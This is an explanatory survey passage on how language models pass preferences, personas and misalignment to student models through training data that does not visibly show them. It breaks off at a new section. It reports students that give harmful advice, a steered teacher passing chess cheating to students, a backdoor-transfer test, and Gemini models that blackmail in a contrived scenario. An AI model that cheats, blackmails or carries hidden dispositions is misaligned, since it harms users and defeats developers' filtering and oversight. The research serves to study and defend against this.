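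Guo and colleagues claim only a "structural correspondence" between this process and Bayesian iterated learning, not a mathematical equivalence, because nobody knows when fine-tuning behaves like sampling from a posterior. They also measured the structure of language, not dispositions. A base model can already form irregular verbs, whereas a preference for owls may be new to it, so the two may fade at different rates.

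## Can a disposition pass through data that never shows it?

In the imagined chains of owl-lovers, each learner read answers that named the owl, so the data showed the preference it passed on. Cloud and colleagues tested whether a student can acquire a disposition that its training data never shows. They found that a student can pick up a favourite animal from lists of numbers, and that harmful behaviour can pass in the same way. They released their results in July 2025, and *Nature* published a later version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026.

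### From an owl-loving teacher to its student

In the main experiment, a teacher whose system prompt tells it to love owls continues lists of numbers, and a student trains on the results. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) reran the experiment with the original code in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, and the sample sizes below are from their rerun. Each teacher wrote 30,000 replies of up to ten numbers, all between 0 and 999. A filter discarded any reply that contained words, separated the numbers incorrectly or was too long. The researchers kept 10,000 of the remaining replies and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them, without the prompt about owls. They then asked this student for its favourite animal 100 times in each of 50 wordings and counted how often it named the teacher's favourite.

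In the *Nature* version, the teacher and student were both GPT-4.1. According to Nature Asia, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a control student whose teacher had no favourite. The preference also passed to the student when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

The effect is less regular in models that anyone can download. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that when Cloud and colleagues used such models, the students picked up a preference for only four animals: the cat, penguin, panda and phoenix. Nief and colleagues attribute the whole effect to LoRA, a common shortcut in fine-tuning, but other researchers dispute this. Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the general result when they tried ten animals with Qwen2.5-7B, but students whose teachers loved elephants,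 dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did.

Preferences for politicians also passed more strongly than preferences for animals. A Qwen student whose teacher favored Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. Preferences could also pass through lists of chess moves, though more weakly. One of the three models showed almost no effect with either kind of data.

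Training on a biased teacher's numbers can also disrupt how a student answers. The Qwen control student gave a proper answer to the animal questions about 99% of the time, but the students of animal-loving teachers did so only about half the time. Some of the change in their answers is therefore general disruption rather than a new favourite animal.

### Passing on harmful behaviour

Cloud and colleagues found that numbers can transmit misalignment as well as harmless traits like a preference for owls. A misaligned model behaves in ways its developers don't want, such as giving dangerous advice. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had been fine-tuned on computer code with security flaws. Earlier research had shown that this kind of training can make a model misaligned on many unrelated subjects.

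The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, from the teacher's lists. Students trained on what remained were still more likely to give harmful answers. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* describes a student that, when asked what it would do as ruler of the world, proposed ending suffering by eliminating humanity. The headline comes from a student's advice to someone fed up with their husband.

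Cloud and colleagues also had the misaligned teacher solve mathematics problems and write out its reasoning. They kept only correct solutions whose reasoning showed no sign of misalignment, and the student still became misaligned. Control students trained on reasoning from aligned teachers did not, so training on mathematical reasoning did not in itself cause the misalignment.

The reasoning experiment is closer to what developers do, since they often train one model on another's correct solutions. But a page of reasoning can contain many more traces of the teacher's disposition than a list of ten numbers can, and the filter may have missed some. The number lists are therefore better evidence that a disposition can pass through data that doesn't show it.

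A later experiment in *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a disposition that shows in what a model does over many steps. The researchers made a teacher model cheat in a chess test by *steering* it, which means adding a fixed pattern to the network's internal activity while it runs. Three students trained only on this teacher's number lists. In 64 attempts at the chess test, two of them cheated or tried to cheat 62.5% of the time, and the third did so 50% of the time.

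One control student learned from an unsteered teacher. The others learned from teachers steered equally strongly in random directions, to check whether numbers from any steered model would damage a student. None of the control students cheated more than before. A readiness to cheat at chess is much closer than a favourite animal to the dispositions that worry developers, although this teacher's disposition was also artificial.

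### Do the numbers contain a hidden message?

The number lists may hint at the teacher's preference in ways the filter misses. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, give the example of a model with a preference for cats that writes more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. In that case, the data would faintly show the preference, and a student might learn about cats from the meaning of the numbers.

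Cloud and colleagues looked for such hints in three ways. They read many of the examples and found no sign of the teacher's disposition. They asked language models to classify the data, and the models could not do so reliably. They also put examples in a model's prompt instead of training it on them, a method called *in-context learning*. A model that read enough of the lists might pick up a readable hint, but this test did not reliably reveal the disposition either. Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that wrote the numbers can't identify the ones associated with a trait better than chance (*Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*).

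Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told the same magazine that the researchers might not have removed every meaningful reference. Failed searches cannot rule this out, because they show only that a difference is hard to find. An owl-loving teacher's lists must differ somehow from a neutral teacher's, or training on either would have the same effect.

The difference between the teachers' sequences is small. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's sequences from a neutral teacher's. Given one sequence of each kind, it would pick the right one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both teachers overused certain numbers about equally, especially ones with consecutive digits such as 123 and 678.

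Hadley and Gultepe report that shuffling the numbers within each reply destroyed the signal in the original experiments. This counts against the idea that the student learns only from how often certain numbers appear, since shuffling changes only their order.

Hadley and Gultepe then added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. They reasoned that noise should blur meaningful connections, such as the one between cats and the number nine, and so weaken any transfer that relied on them. But if the transfer depended on accidental connections inside the network, noise should strengthen it by adding more of them. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. They don't claim that accidental connections are the only cause, but the result is hard to explain if the transfer depends on what the numbers mean.

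A preference can pass even through text that contradicts it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teachers with a favourite animal paraphrased passages, and filters kept only faithful paraphrases. Students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the passages were unrelated to it and by 18.1 points when they contradicted it. For eagles, the increases were 11.1 and 12.8 points. If students had been learning from the meaning of the text, the contradictory passages should have raised the preference much less. However, a teacher's tone could come through more easily in paraphrases than in numbers.

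### Why copying numbers can change a preference

Cloud compares a neural network to a set of pushpins joined by strings. If training pulls one string in the student towards its position in the teacher, other parts of the student move closer to the teacher too. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about when this happens.

Suppose a model has only two weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at zero. The number it writes is *a* + *b*, and its fondness for owls is 3*a* − *b*. A developer trains one copy, the teacher, to like owls. Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on that fondness, so *a* rises to 0.3 and *b* falls to −0.1. The teacher's fondness for owls is now 1, and the number it writes has also changed, from 0 to 0.2.

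A student starts with both weights at zero and trains only to write the same number as the teacher. Both weights affect the number equally, so both rise to 0.1. The student now writes 0.2, and its fondness for owls has risen to 3 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.2, although nothing in its training mentioned owls. Training moved *b* in the wrong direction, but the change in *a* outweighed this.

For a network of any size, let *θ*<sub>0</sub> be the weights that both models start with. Let *L*<sub>T</sub> be the teacher's loss, a score that falls as a model gets better at the teacher's training task. One small training step changes the teacher's weights by Δ<sub>T</sub>, in the direction that lowers this loss fastest. The teacher's outputs then change by about *J*Δ<sub>T</sub>, where *J* is the matrix of how much each output changes per unit change in each weight.

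The student takes a small step towards reproducing those outputs. If training penalises the squared difference between the two models' outputs, the student's weights change by:

Δ<sub>S</sub> = *α* *J*<sup>⊤</sup>*J* Δ<sub>T</sub>

Here *α* is a positive number that sets the size of the step, and *J*<sup>⊤</sup> is *J* with its rows and columns swapped. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, describe this as the core of the theorem. To see whether the student is moving in the same general direction as the teacher, multiply the two changes weight by weight and add up the results:

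Δ<sub>T</sub> · Δ<sub>S</sub> = *α* ‖*J*Δ<sub>T</sub>‖² ≥ 0

The right-hand side is a square multiplied by a positive number, so it can't be negative. The teacher moved in the direction that lowers its loss fastest, so a small enough student step that doesn't point against that direction can't raise the loss:

*L*<sub>T</sub>(*θ*<sub>0</sub> + Δ<sub>S</sub>) ≤ *L*<sub>T</sub>(*θ*<sub>0</sub>)

In other words, a small step towards imitating the teacher can't make the student worse at what the teacher learned. The argument doesn't depend on which inputs the student trains on, so it covers lists of numbers as well as essays about owls.

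The transfer depends on the shared starting point. A second model could also have *a* + *b* as its number but *b* − 3*a* as its fondness for owls. If it learned to write the first teacher's number, its fondness for owls would fall by 0.2.

### What the theorem doesn't guarantee

Under the theorem, the effect can be zero. If the two-weight teacher had raised *a* by 0.2 and lowered *b* by 0.2, its number would not have changed and the student would have had nothing to learn from.

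Zhang and Chen found that something close to this happens in real networks. They trained small networks to recognise both digits and clothing, then trained a teacher network to confuse trousers with sandals. Student networks copied only the teacher's answers about digits. In one simple type of network, the students made the clothing mistake about 41% as often as their teacher. Students that were convolutional networks, which are designed for images, hardly made it.

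The theorem also covers only one small step from the shared starting point, while real training takes many. Once the first step has changed the student's weights, the next may no longer move it towards the teacher. In another of Zhang and Chen's experiments, students learned more as training moved the teacher further from the starting point, but beyond a certain distance they began to do worse.

The theorem also doesn't strictly cover the best-known experiment, because the owl-loving teacher got its preference from a system prompt, which doesn't change its weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that such a prompt has much the same effect as steering the model. This suggests a connection to the theorem, but the finding is experimental, covers only certain models, and doesn't follow from the theorem.

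### Learning digits from random noise

Cloud and colleagues also tested the idea on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and a few extra outputs that have no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher on labelled digits using only the ten digit outputs, but the extra outputs changed too because they depend on the same internal units.

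Cloud and colleagues then trained a student with the same starting weights as the teacher to match only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student learned to recognise digits without ever seeing a handwritten digit or the teacher's digit outputs. In an earlier experiment by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, a student learned to recognise the digit 3 without seeing one, but it did see the teacher's digit outputs for other images, which showed how much each image resembled a 3.

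Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment 100 times with three extra outputs. The students recognised 55% of digits on average, with results ranging from 26% to 76%. Guessing would give 10%.

They also checked what happened after the first step. Throughout training, about 78% of the student's steps pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. The tendency was very weak, but when the researchers removed it from every step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student still matched the extra outputs just as well. So in this network, the effect the theorem describes for a single step continued throughout training.

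In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) also found that the student had to begin with the teacher's starting weights. They explain that random noise works better than real images because it activates more parts of the network, so matching the teacher's outputs on noise constrains more of the student's weights.

Recognising digits is an ability, not a disposition. The experiment shows that training on meaningless outputs can transfer something the teacher learned, but it can't show how easily a language model's dispositions transfer.

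### Which pairs of models transmit?

To test whether transfer depends on a shared base model, Cloud and colleagues trained students on numbers generated by teachers with a different base model from their own. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, passed its animal preferences to students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not to students based on Qwen2.5. Transfer also generally failed between different GPT models.

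The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which did transmit preferences to each other. Cloud and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. The *Nature* version therefore says that the teacher and student need "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models".

These results are further evidence against a hidden message. Qwen2.5 can read numbers and answer questions about owls, so it should have been able to learn from any generally meaningful hint. But Cloud and colleagues ran only five tests for some pairs of models, each with a different animal. That is enough to show transfer between unrelated models was unreliable, but the tests could have missed a weak effect.

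### Why people don't learn this way

Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, gave Live Science the analogy of a professor who drinks and gambles outside class but talks only about underwater basket weaving in class. It would be astonishing if students who had only heard about baskets became addicted to alcohol and gambling.

The word "subliminal" may make the effect sound more familiar than it is. In psychology, a subliminal message is one that people don't consciously notice, such as a word that flashes on a screen too briefly to read. People could read the word if it stayed on the screen longer, but nobody has found a comparable way to detect a preference for owls in a list of numbers.

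The Bayesian learners in Griffiths and Kalish's proof are a better comparison, because they are given the probability that each kind of teacher would produce any particular data. If owl-lovers wrote even slightly different numbers from cat-lovers, such a learner could work out which kind of person had written a list, provided the list was long enough. People don't know how a love of owls would affect somebody's choice of numbers. A student model lacks this information too, but it starts with the same weights as its teacher, and a change that makes those weights produce the teacher's numbers can also make them produce the teacher's preferences.

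No two people start with the same brain, since even identical twins have different connections between their brain cells. Learning from somebody also doesn't adjust all of those connections to reproduce that person's output. Copying out a page of someone else's numbers may change a person's brain a little, but there is no reason to expect that change to shift their tastes toward the writer's.

Hidden transmission also limits the kinds of selection that Boyd and Richerson described. Direct bias can't act on a disposition that neither the learner nor a filter can detect in the data, but indirect bias can, even if a developer checks every answer the chosen teacher writes.

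## What carries the hidden signal, and when does it fail?

Cloud and colleagues' theorem explains how a student that copies a teacher's numbers can also move towards sharing the teacher's favourite animal. It doesn't identify which numbers matter or what changes inside the student. Researchers have since proposed four explanations. Some concern the numbers and others the network, so more than one could be right. Researchers have also argued about whether the effect would survive ordinary training.

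### Do a few numbers carry the preference?

Language models write in tokens, which can be words, parts of words or numbers. Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It computes these tens of thousands of probabilities from a much shorter list of internal values, so it can't adjust each one independently.

Zur and colleagues suggested in 2025 that this limit ties unrelated tokens together, an effect they call *token entanglement*. In an example from Nief and colleagues, a model that becomes more likely to write "owl" also becomes more likely to write "087", and vice versa. A teacher model that favors owls would then write "087" unusually often, and a student that copied this pattern would become more likely to write "owl".

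But Blank and colleagues report that when Schrodi and colleagues removed entangled tokens from the training data, students still acquired the preference. Blank and colleagues also report that a student of a cat-loving teacher never answers "cat" when asked for its *least* favourite animal. If training had only made the word "cat" more likely, it should appear in those answers too.

Schrodi and colleagues point instead to *divergence tokens*. Suppose an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher continue the same list of numbers. They would write the same number at most positions, but at one position the first would write 298 and the second 301. The number at that position is a divergence token. According to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), students that trained only on divergence tokens still acquired the preference, and masking those tokens (leaving them in the text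 but not training the student to predict them) weakened it. Nief and colleagues say that masking them eliminated the effect.

Later measurements mostly agree. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* compares how likely each token in a reply is under a prompt to love owls and under neutral prompts. On average, five tokens per reply account for about 67% of the total difference. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) estimates how much each token influenced the student. For most animals, the most influential tokens were largely divergence tokens, and training on influential tokens that weren't divergence tokens didn't pass on the preference. The pattern was weaker in the OLMo model.

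Divergence tokens help to locate the signal. They don't explain why learning to write 298 instead of 301 should change a favourite animal.

### One direction inside the network

Blank and colleagues looked for the answer in the network's internal activity, which is a long list of values at each layer. They recorded this activity, *h*, just before a model began its reply, and calculated two average differences:

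*v*<sub>teacher</sub> = *h*(original model, cat prompt) − *h*(original model, neutral prompt)

*v*<sub>student</sub> = *h*(student, neutral prompt) − *h*(original model, neutral prompt)

A *steering vector* is a pattern that researchers add to a model to change its behavior. The teacher's vector represents the effect of telling the model to love cats, and the student's represents the effect of training on the cat-lover's numbers. During training, the student's vector pointed increasingly in the same direction as the teacher's. For the student of a neutral teacher, the similarity stayed at about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

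The similarity could have been a side effect, so Blank and colleagues intervened. When they kept the cat prompt but removed *v*<sub>teacher</sub> from the teacher's activity while it wrote its lists, students acquired almost no preference. Students did acquire the preference when the prompt was replaced with the vector. Resetting a trained student's activity along *v*<sub>student</sub> to its original level removed more than half of the preference, though Blank and colleagues don't claim that the vector explains everything.

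The vector can carry a persona as well as a favourite animal. When asked to describe its typical day, a student trained only on numbers from a teacher that had been told it was a pirate replied, "Arrr, plundering, drinking, map-reading, and womanizing. Ahoy!"

Blank and colleagues also used steering to predict which preferences would pass to a student. For four of the 16 animals they tried in Qwen2.5-7B (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), steering with the animal's vector never made the model name that animal, and none of those four preferences passed to a student. But Feng and colleagues later found that preferences for rabbits and frogs passed strongly to the same model under different training settings, so weak steering doesn't rule out transmission.

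Hadley and Gultepe raise a more direct objection. They trained a steering vector on the teacher's numbers and left the rest of the student unchanged. If a single vector were all the student had to learn, this should have worked. It worked very well when the teacher had been steered, but failed when the teacher had a system prompt. A prompt probably has a more complicated effect than one fixed vector, even if a vector reproduces much of it.

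The explanation also does not cover the small network that learned to recognise digits from noise. When Blank and colleagues restricted a student in that experiment to learning fixed additions to its activity, it did little better than chance.

### Many weak pushes

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a more general explanation that doesn't need a teacher to write anything. They start from an approximate rule for the probability that a model gives response *r* to prompt *p* under system prompt *s*:

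log *P*(*r* | *p*, *s*) ≈ *ψ*(*p*, *r*) · *φ*(*s*)

Here *ψ* is a list of numbers describing the prompt and response, and *φ* is a list describing the system prompt. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Each list might have about 10,000 entries.

Under this rule, telling a model to love owls makes almost every response slightly more or less likely, including responses about tax returns. A single response carries almost no information about owls. But if a developer trains a student on thousands of responses that the owl prompt makes slightly more likely, their small effects on the student add up.

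Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this on existing preference data, in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer. They scored each pair by how much a system prompt increased a model's preference for the better answer. Suppose the model is normally twice as likely to give the better answer as the worse one, and three times as likely when the system prompt tells it to love owls. The score is then ln 3 − ln 2, or about 0.41. They trained a student model on the highest-scoring pairs. In one demonstration, the student answered in Spanish even though the data contained no Spanish.

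Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) report in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that the effect passes between model families. They used a small OLMo model to choose 25,000 pairs from a set of 740,000 that favoured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. They then trained that model and four unrelated ones, and the chosen pairs increased sycophancy more than random pairs did. These pairs are ordinary prose on many subjects, so the result doesn't show that number lists would work as widely.

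One interpretation, from MIT lecture notes, is that such effects strengthen tendencies a model already has rather than give it entirely new information. That seems right for owls, since a student model must already have a concept of owls before training on lists of numbers can make it prefer them.

### Changing a preference without a teacher

The most surprising evidence for small pushes comes from random numbers. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) filled 19,990 training examples with numbers between 0 and 999 from a random number generator, so no model with a favourite animal helped write them.

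They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on all the numbers. For each number in each list, they then estimated whether learning to write it would push this copy towards or away from naming the elephant as its favourite animal. They then trained fresh copies of the original model on the same lists, but masked the 27% of numbers with the strongest estimated push away from elephants.

The original model named the elephant 17% of the time, and the new students named it 80% of the time. Masking numbers at random barely changed the students' rate, but masking the most pro-elephant numbers reduced it to about zero. The same method raised the rate for the cat from 2% to 54% but barely changed the rate for the polar bear.

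The preference here shifted through many numbers that each had a small effect, rather than through a few special ones. When Long and Paulo masked one tenth of the ranking at a time, the elephant's share rose steadily from 1% with the most pro-elephant tenth masked to 50% with the most anti-elephant tenth masked. Divergence tokens may still matter most in a real teacher's lists.

The information about elephants came from the choice of which numbers to mask, not from the random numbers themselves. That choice depended on the model's own answers about animals, so this isn't a case of inheritance. The most effective numbers to mask differed between models, and even between training runs that used the same method with different random seeds. The ranking of numbers also had to come from a copy of the model that had already trained on them. When Long and Paulo ranked them with the model as it was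 before that training, the elephant's share rose only to 25–28%. They describe the work as preliminary and don't know why the method succeeds.

### Acquiring a related preference instead

A student doesn't always acquire the preference its teacher had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers favourite colours, animals or cities, and measured how training changed the probability of all 30 possible answers in each category. For a teacher's preference *z* and a possible answer *z*′, they calculated:

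*SL*(*z*, *z*′) = average of log [ *P*<sub>after</sub>(*z*′) / *P*<sub>before</sub>(*z*′) ]

The average is over ten wordings of the question. When the teacher's favourite colour was emerald, "green" gained more than "emerald". Nief and colleagues similarly noticed that students of teachers that preferred wolves often chose the wolverine, and students of teachers that preferred dragonflies often chose bees.

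The teacher's preferred answer gained the most in 222 of 900 cases (about 25%), compared with the 3% expected if all 30 answers had an equal chance. In all 30 settings tested, preferences also passed more strongly within groups, such as shades of a similar colour, than between groups.

The student therefore seems to learn the teacher's general preference before its specific one. Zhao and Zhong found that early training shifted whole groups of similar answers, and that differences within groups emerged later. This is closer to the reconstruction that Sperber described than to exact copying. A researcher who counted only mentions of emerald could wrongly conclude that the student had inherited nothing, even though it had come to prefer green.

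In twelve settings with Qwen2.5, Zhao and Zhong used the same results to compare explanations by checking how well different measures predicted which preferences would increase.

| Measure | Correlation with actual transfer |
|---|---|
| How much the teacher's steering vector raises each answer | 0.35 to 0.81 |
| How similarly two preferences change the teacher's first number | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| Two measures based on entangled tokens | −0.13 to 0.44 |

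This favours steering over entanglement. But the measures in the last two rows use only the first item a teacher writes, so they miss any part of the signal that shuffling destroys.

### Does the effect depend on LoRA?

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model, which takes a lot of computing power. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If a layer's weights form a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the simplest version of LoRA learns one number for each row and one for each column, or 2,000 numbers instead of a million. It changes each weight by the product of its row's number and its column's number. The *rank* is how many of these row-and-column patterns LoRA adds together, so LoRA with a rank of 8 learns 16,000 numbers and can make more complicated changes.

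Most experiments with downloadable models used LoRA. Nief and colleagues varied the LoRA rank in Qwen2.5-7B and found that the effect rose and then fell as the rank increased. Student models whose teachers had a preference for cats named the cat 39% of the time at rank 8 but only about 1% of the time at rank 256, below the original model's 9.5%. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of LoRA.

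Blank and colleagues also saw the effect disappear under full fine-tuning, in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. But when they steered the teacher instead of prompting it, some dispositions did pass to the student under full fine-tuning, though less strongly and less consistently. They think the student learns a steering vector either way, but usually too weakly to notice without LoRA.

If Nief and colleagues are right, developers could avoid the problem in ordinary training by fine-tuning all the weights. If Blank and colleagues are right, full fine-tuning only weakens the effect, and a stronger signal could bring it back.

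In November 2026, Feng and colleagues found that more data restores the transfer of a teacher's preference. When they trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher that prefers cats, students with rank-1 LoRA named the cat 87% of the time, while fully fine-tuned students named it only 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, the preference passed strongly at every rank they tested and under full fine-tuning. A preference for dogs needed a million lists to pass strongly under full fine-tuning.

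Feng and colleagues also explained the rise and fall. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank, but low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each rank, the lowest ranks passed on the preference most strongly.

A different model gave similar results. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the students were Qwen3-VL models trained on 100,000 lists. Training typically made the teacher's preferred answer about 48 times as likely at rank 8 and still about 31 times as likely at rank 256. Fully fine-tuned students of a cat-loving teacher also produced cats more often than the original model.

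LoRA isn't necessary, but it helps, perhaps because it makes the training lists harder to memorise. Feng and colleagues suggest that a preference for cats is a simple change that makes many different lists slightly easier to predict, but a student with plenty of freedom can memorise the lists instead. Using more distinct lists also makes memorising harder. For high-rank students, going through 25,800 different lists twice was more effective than repeating 10,000 lists 40 times.

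If this is correct, other ways of restricting the student should also help. Feng and colleagues tried a penalty that keeps changes to the model small. A rank-128 student trained on 10,000 lists never named the cat without the penalty, but did so 78% of the time with it. The penalty caused this side effect even though developers use such penalties to prevent side effects from training.

The same reasoning may explain a dispute about training algorithms. Blank and colleagues found that the effect needed an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Plain gradient descent failed, apparently because very large updates to a few weights outweighed the rest. But Nief and colleagues found that plain gradient descent worked. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, it worked with 100,000 different lists but not with 10,000 lists repeated to give the same number of training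 steps.

These results show what is possible rather than what is typical, because Feng and colleagues reported each student at the learning rate where it picked up the most preference while still writing coherently. A developer would be more likely to choose the rate at which the student best predicts new lists. When Feng and colleagues did that, preferences for cats and dolphins still passed at low ranks, but preferences for owls and dogs hardly did.

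More complicated dispositions may also behave differently. Feng and colleagues tested a *backdoor*, a habit that appears only after a particular trigger. The teacher answered in French when a question contained a woman's name, and otherwise in English. This habit passed best at ranks 3 to 8, and full fine-tuning didn't pass it on at any learning rate they tried. They tested only one teacher with this habit and didn't try the much larger datasets that had made the animal preferences pass.

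### When a student misses the signal

The numbers may carry information about a teacher's preference even when a student trained on them doesn't acquire it. Hu and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, the teacher's own system prompt predicts its number lists better than any other prompt. They therefore searched for the prompt that best predicted a set of 10,000 lists.

Hu and colleagues began their search by putting a string of values where a system prompt would go. They trained these values, but not the model's weights, until the model predicted the lists as well as possible. They then asked the model to put its "system prompt" into words, and kept the sentences that best predicted the lists. In 18 of 20 attempts with Qwen2.5-7B, the prompt named the right animal. One prompt described an assistant with "a profound love for cats".

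People and chatbots cannot spot the preference by reading the lists, but this kind of search usually can. However, Hu and colleagues tested it only on data they knew contained a hidden effect.

The search also recovered the animal from lists written by Llama 3 teachers, although students based on the same models had hardly changed. Hu and colleagues suspected that the usual training method made it hard for a student to learn something that works like a system prompt. They added 16 random tokens or emojis to the student's system prompt and, in a separate test, trained only the part of the network that converts tokens into internal values. The Llama students acquired preferences with either change.

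A student can also have a preference that a test doesn't reveal. Nief and colleagues trained a student on an owl-loving teacher's numbers with Qwen's standard system prompt, which begins by telling the model its name. The student named the owl 21% of the time when tested with that prompt, but only 1% of the time without it. For cats and eagles, LoRA's changes at the word "Qwen" were enough to produce most of the effect. A developer who trains a model under one system prompt and tests it under another could miss an inherited disposition, which might reappear when a user restores the first prompt.

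Transmission through numbers is most reliable when the student starts as a copy of the teacher, trains on many different examples with limited freedom to memorise them, and keeps the same system prompt afterwards. Starting the student from a different model is the most dependable way to prevent it. In Blank and colleagues' tests, number lists from a Qwen2.5-7B model that favoured cats raised the cat's share from 2% to 68% in students based on the same model, but changed it by less than four percentage points in students based on four other sizes of Qwen2.5. Researchers have reversed most of the other failures by changing the training, at least for simple preferences. So even if one student learns nothing from a dataset, another trained differently on the same data may still pick up the teacher's disposition.

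## Do dispositions pass between models that started out different?

Lists of numbers rarely pass on a preference when the student starts from a different model. But developers mostly train on prose, code and records of agents at work, which can visibly contain a habit. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) compared the working habits of ten coding agents, including a Qwen model trained on the work of Anthropic's Claude 3.7. On a scale from 0 (two agents take the same actions in the same proportions) to 1 (they have no actions in common), this student was 0.25 from its teacher, about half the distance between other pairs. Both were unusually likely to create a file and immediately run a test. The comparison didn't include the Qwen model before this training, so it can't show how much of the resemblance was new.

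It is less obvious whether a disposition can pass between different models after developers remove the examples that show it.

### Changing who answers the prompts

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, investigated three "hereditary traits" in Gemini: doubt that the year is 2026, negative emotion, and blackmail in a contrived scenario. The team suspected that the traits came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Its *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that two pretrained Gemini models given only this kind of post-training had behaved much like the released versions on a range of safety tests. The team doesn't claim that this holds for other companies' models.

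The team had found that deleting the fine-tuning examples that show a trait often works badly as a remedy. To find out why, they took 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model without the three traits. They then trained copies of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on these prompts, changing only which models had written the answers. One copy trained on the answers in Olmo's data, which the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written, and the others on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1.

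The student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's data doubted the date and blackmailed, while the student trained on Olmo's data showed neither trait. The other students' scores also broadly followed their teachers', though students doubted the date less often than their teachers did and blackmailed more often.

The low blackmail score of the student trained on Olmo's data doesn't seem to be due to inability. That student noticed the opportunity for blackmail slightly less often than the other students, but when it did notice, it was also the least likely to act on it.

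Negative emotion followed a different pattern. It fell when the team switched from Gemini's usual fine-tuning prompts to Olmo's, and which model answered Olmo's prompts made little difference. The cause may be something in Gemini's prompts, or in how Gemini answers particularly frustrating ones.

### Replacing answers works better than deleting them

The team next looked for the prompts that mattered most. It picked out 734 where either Gemini's answer or the answer in Olmo's data mentioned a date, and 540 where either answer involved role-play. It then trained students on different combinations of answers. The date prompts had the same effect on date confusion as the role-play prompts had on blackmail:

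| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Does the student have the trait? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| Deleted | Gemini's | Yes |
| Deleted | Olmo's | No |

So between 5% and 7% of the answers could determine whether the trait appeared, yet deleting them had almost no effect. A student trained without date prompts can only learn how to treat dates from Gemini's other answers, and apparently it still picks up Gemini's habit. If another model answers the date prompts instead, the student gets hundreds of examples of a different way to treat dates.

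The team thinks Gemini blackmails because it readily plays a role, and that a student that picks up this readiness becomes willing to blackmail too. A filter for blackmail would not remove a harmless story told in character. Blackmail also seemed to have many possible sources. It became more common when Gemini answered just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, each of which Gemini or the model behind Olmo's data had refused.

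Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, also had trouble removing habits by deleting training examples. They scored 25,000 of Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples for how much each was likely to contribute to seven behaviours, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. The scores came from an AI judge, the model's internal activity, or estimates of each example's effect on training. Removing the 10% with the highest scores generally worked no better than removing 10% at random. The main exception was refusing harmful requests, which became less common.

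The same methods could remove a behaviour with a clear source. When Rosser and Lee trained a model on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations, it gave misaligned answers 19% of the time. The AI judge flagged 97% of the bad examples, and removing everything it flagged reduced the rate to zero.

Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the other behaviours were already present in the model as part of a general way of acting like an assistant, and that almost any fine-tuning would bring them out. A model trained only on coding problems still came to lean liberal and present both sides of an issue. This helps explain why filtering fails, but it isn't evidence of inheritance, because these behaviours may not have come from the models that wrote the fine-tuning answers.

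### Teachers and students from different companies

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash start from different weights but come from the same family. In July 2026 an independent researcher repeated the test with models that anyone can download, pairing teachers and students from different companies. Each teacher answered 20,000 prompts from the same source that Google DeepMind used.

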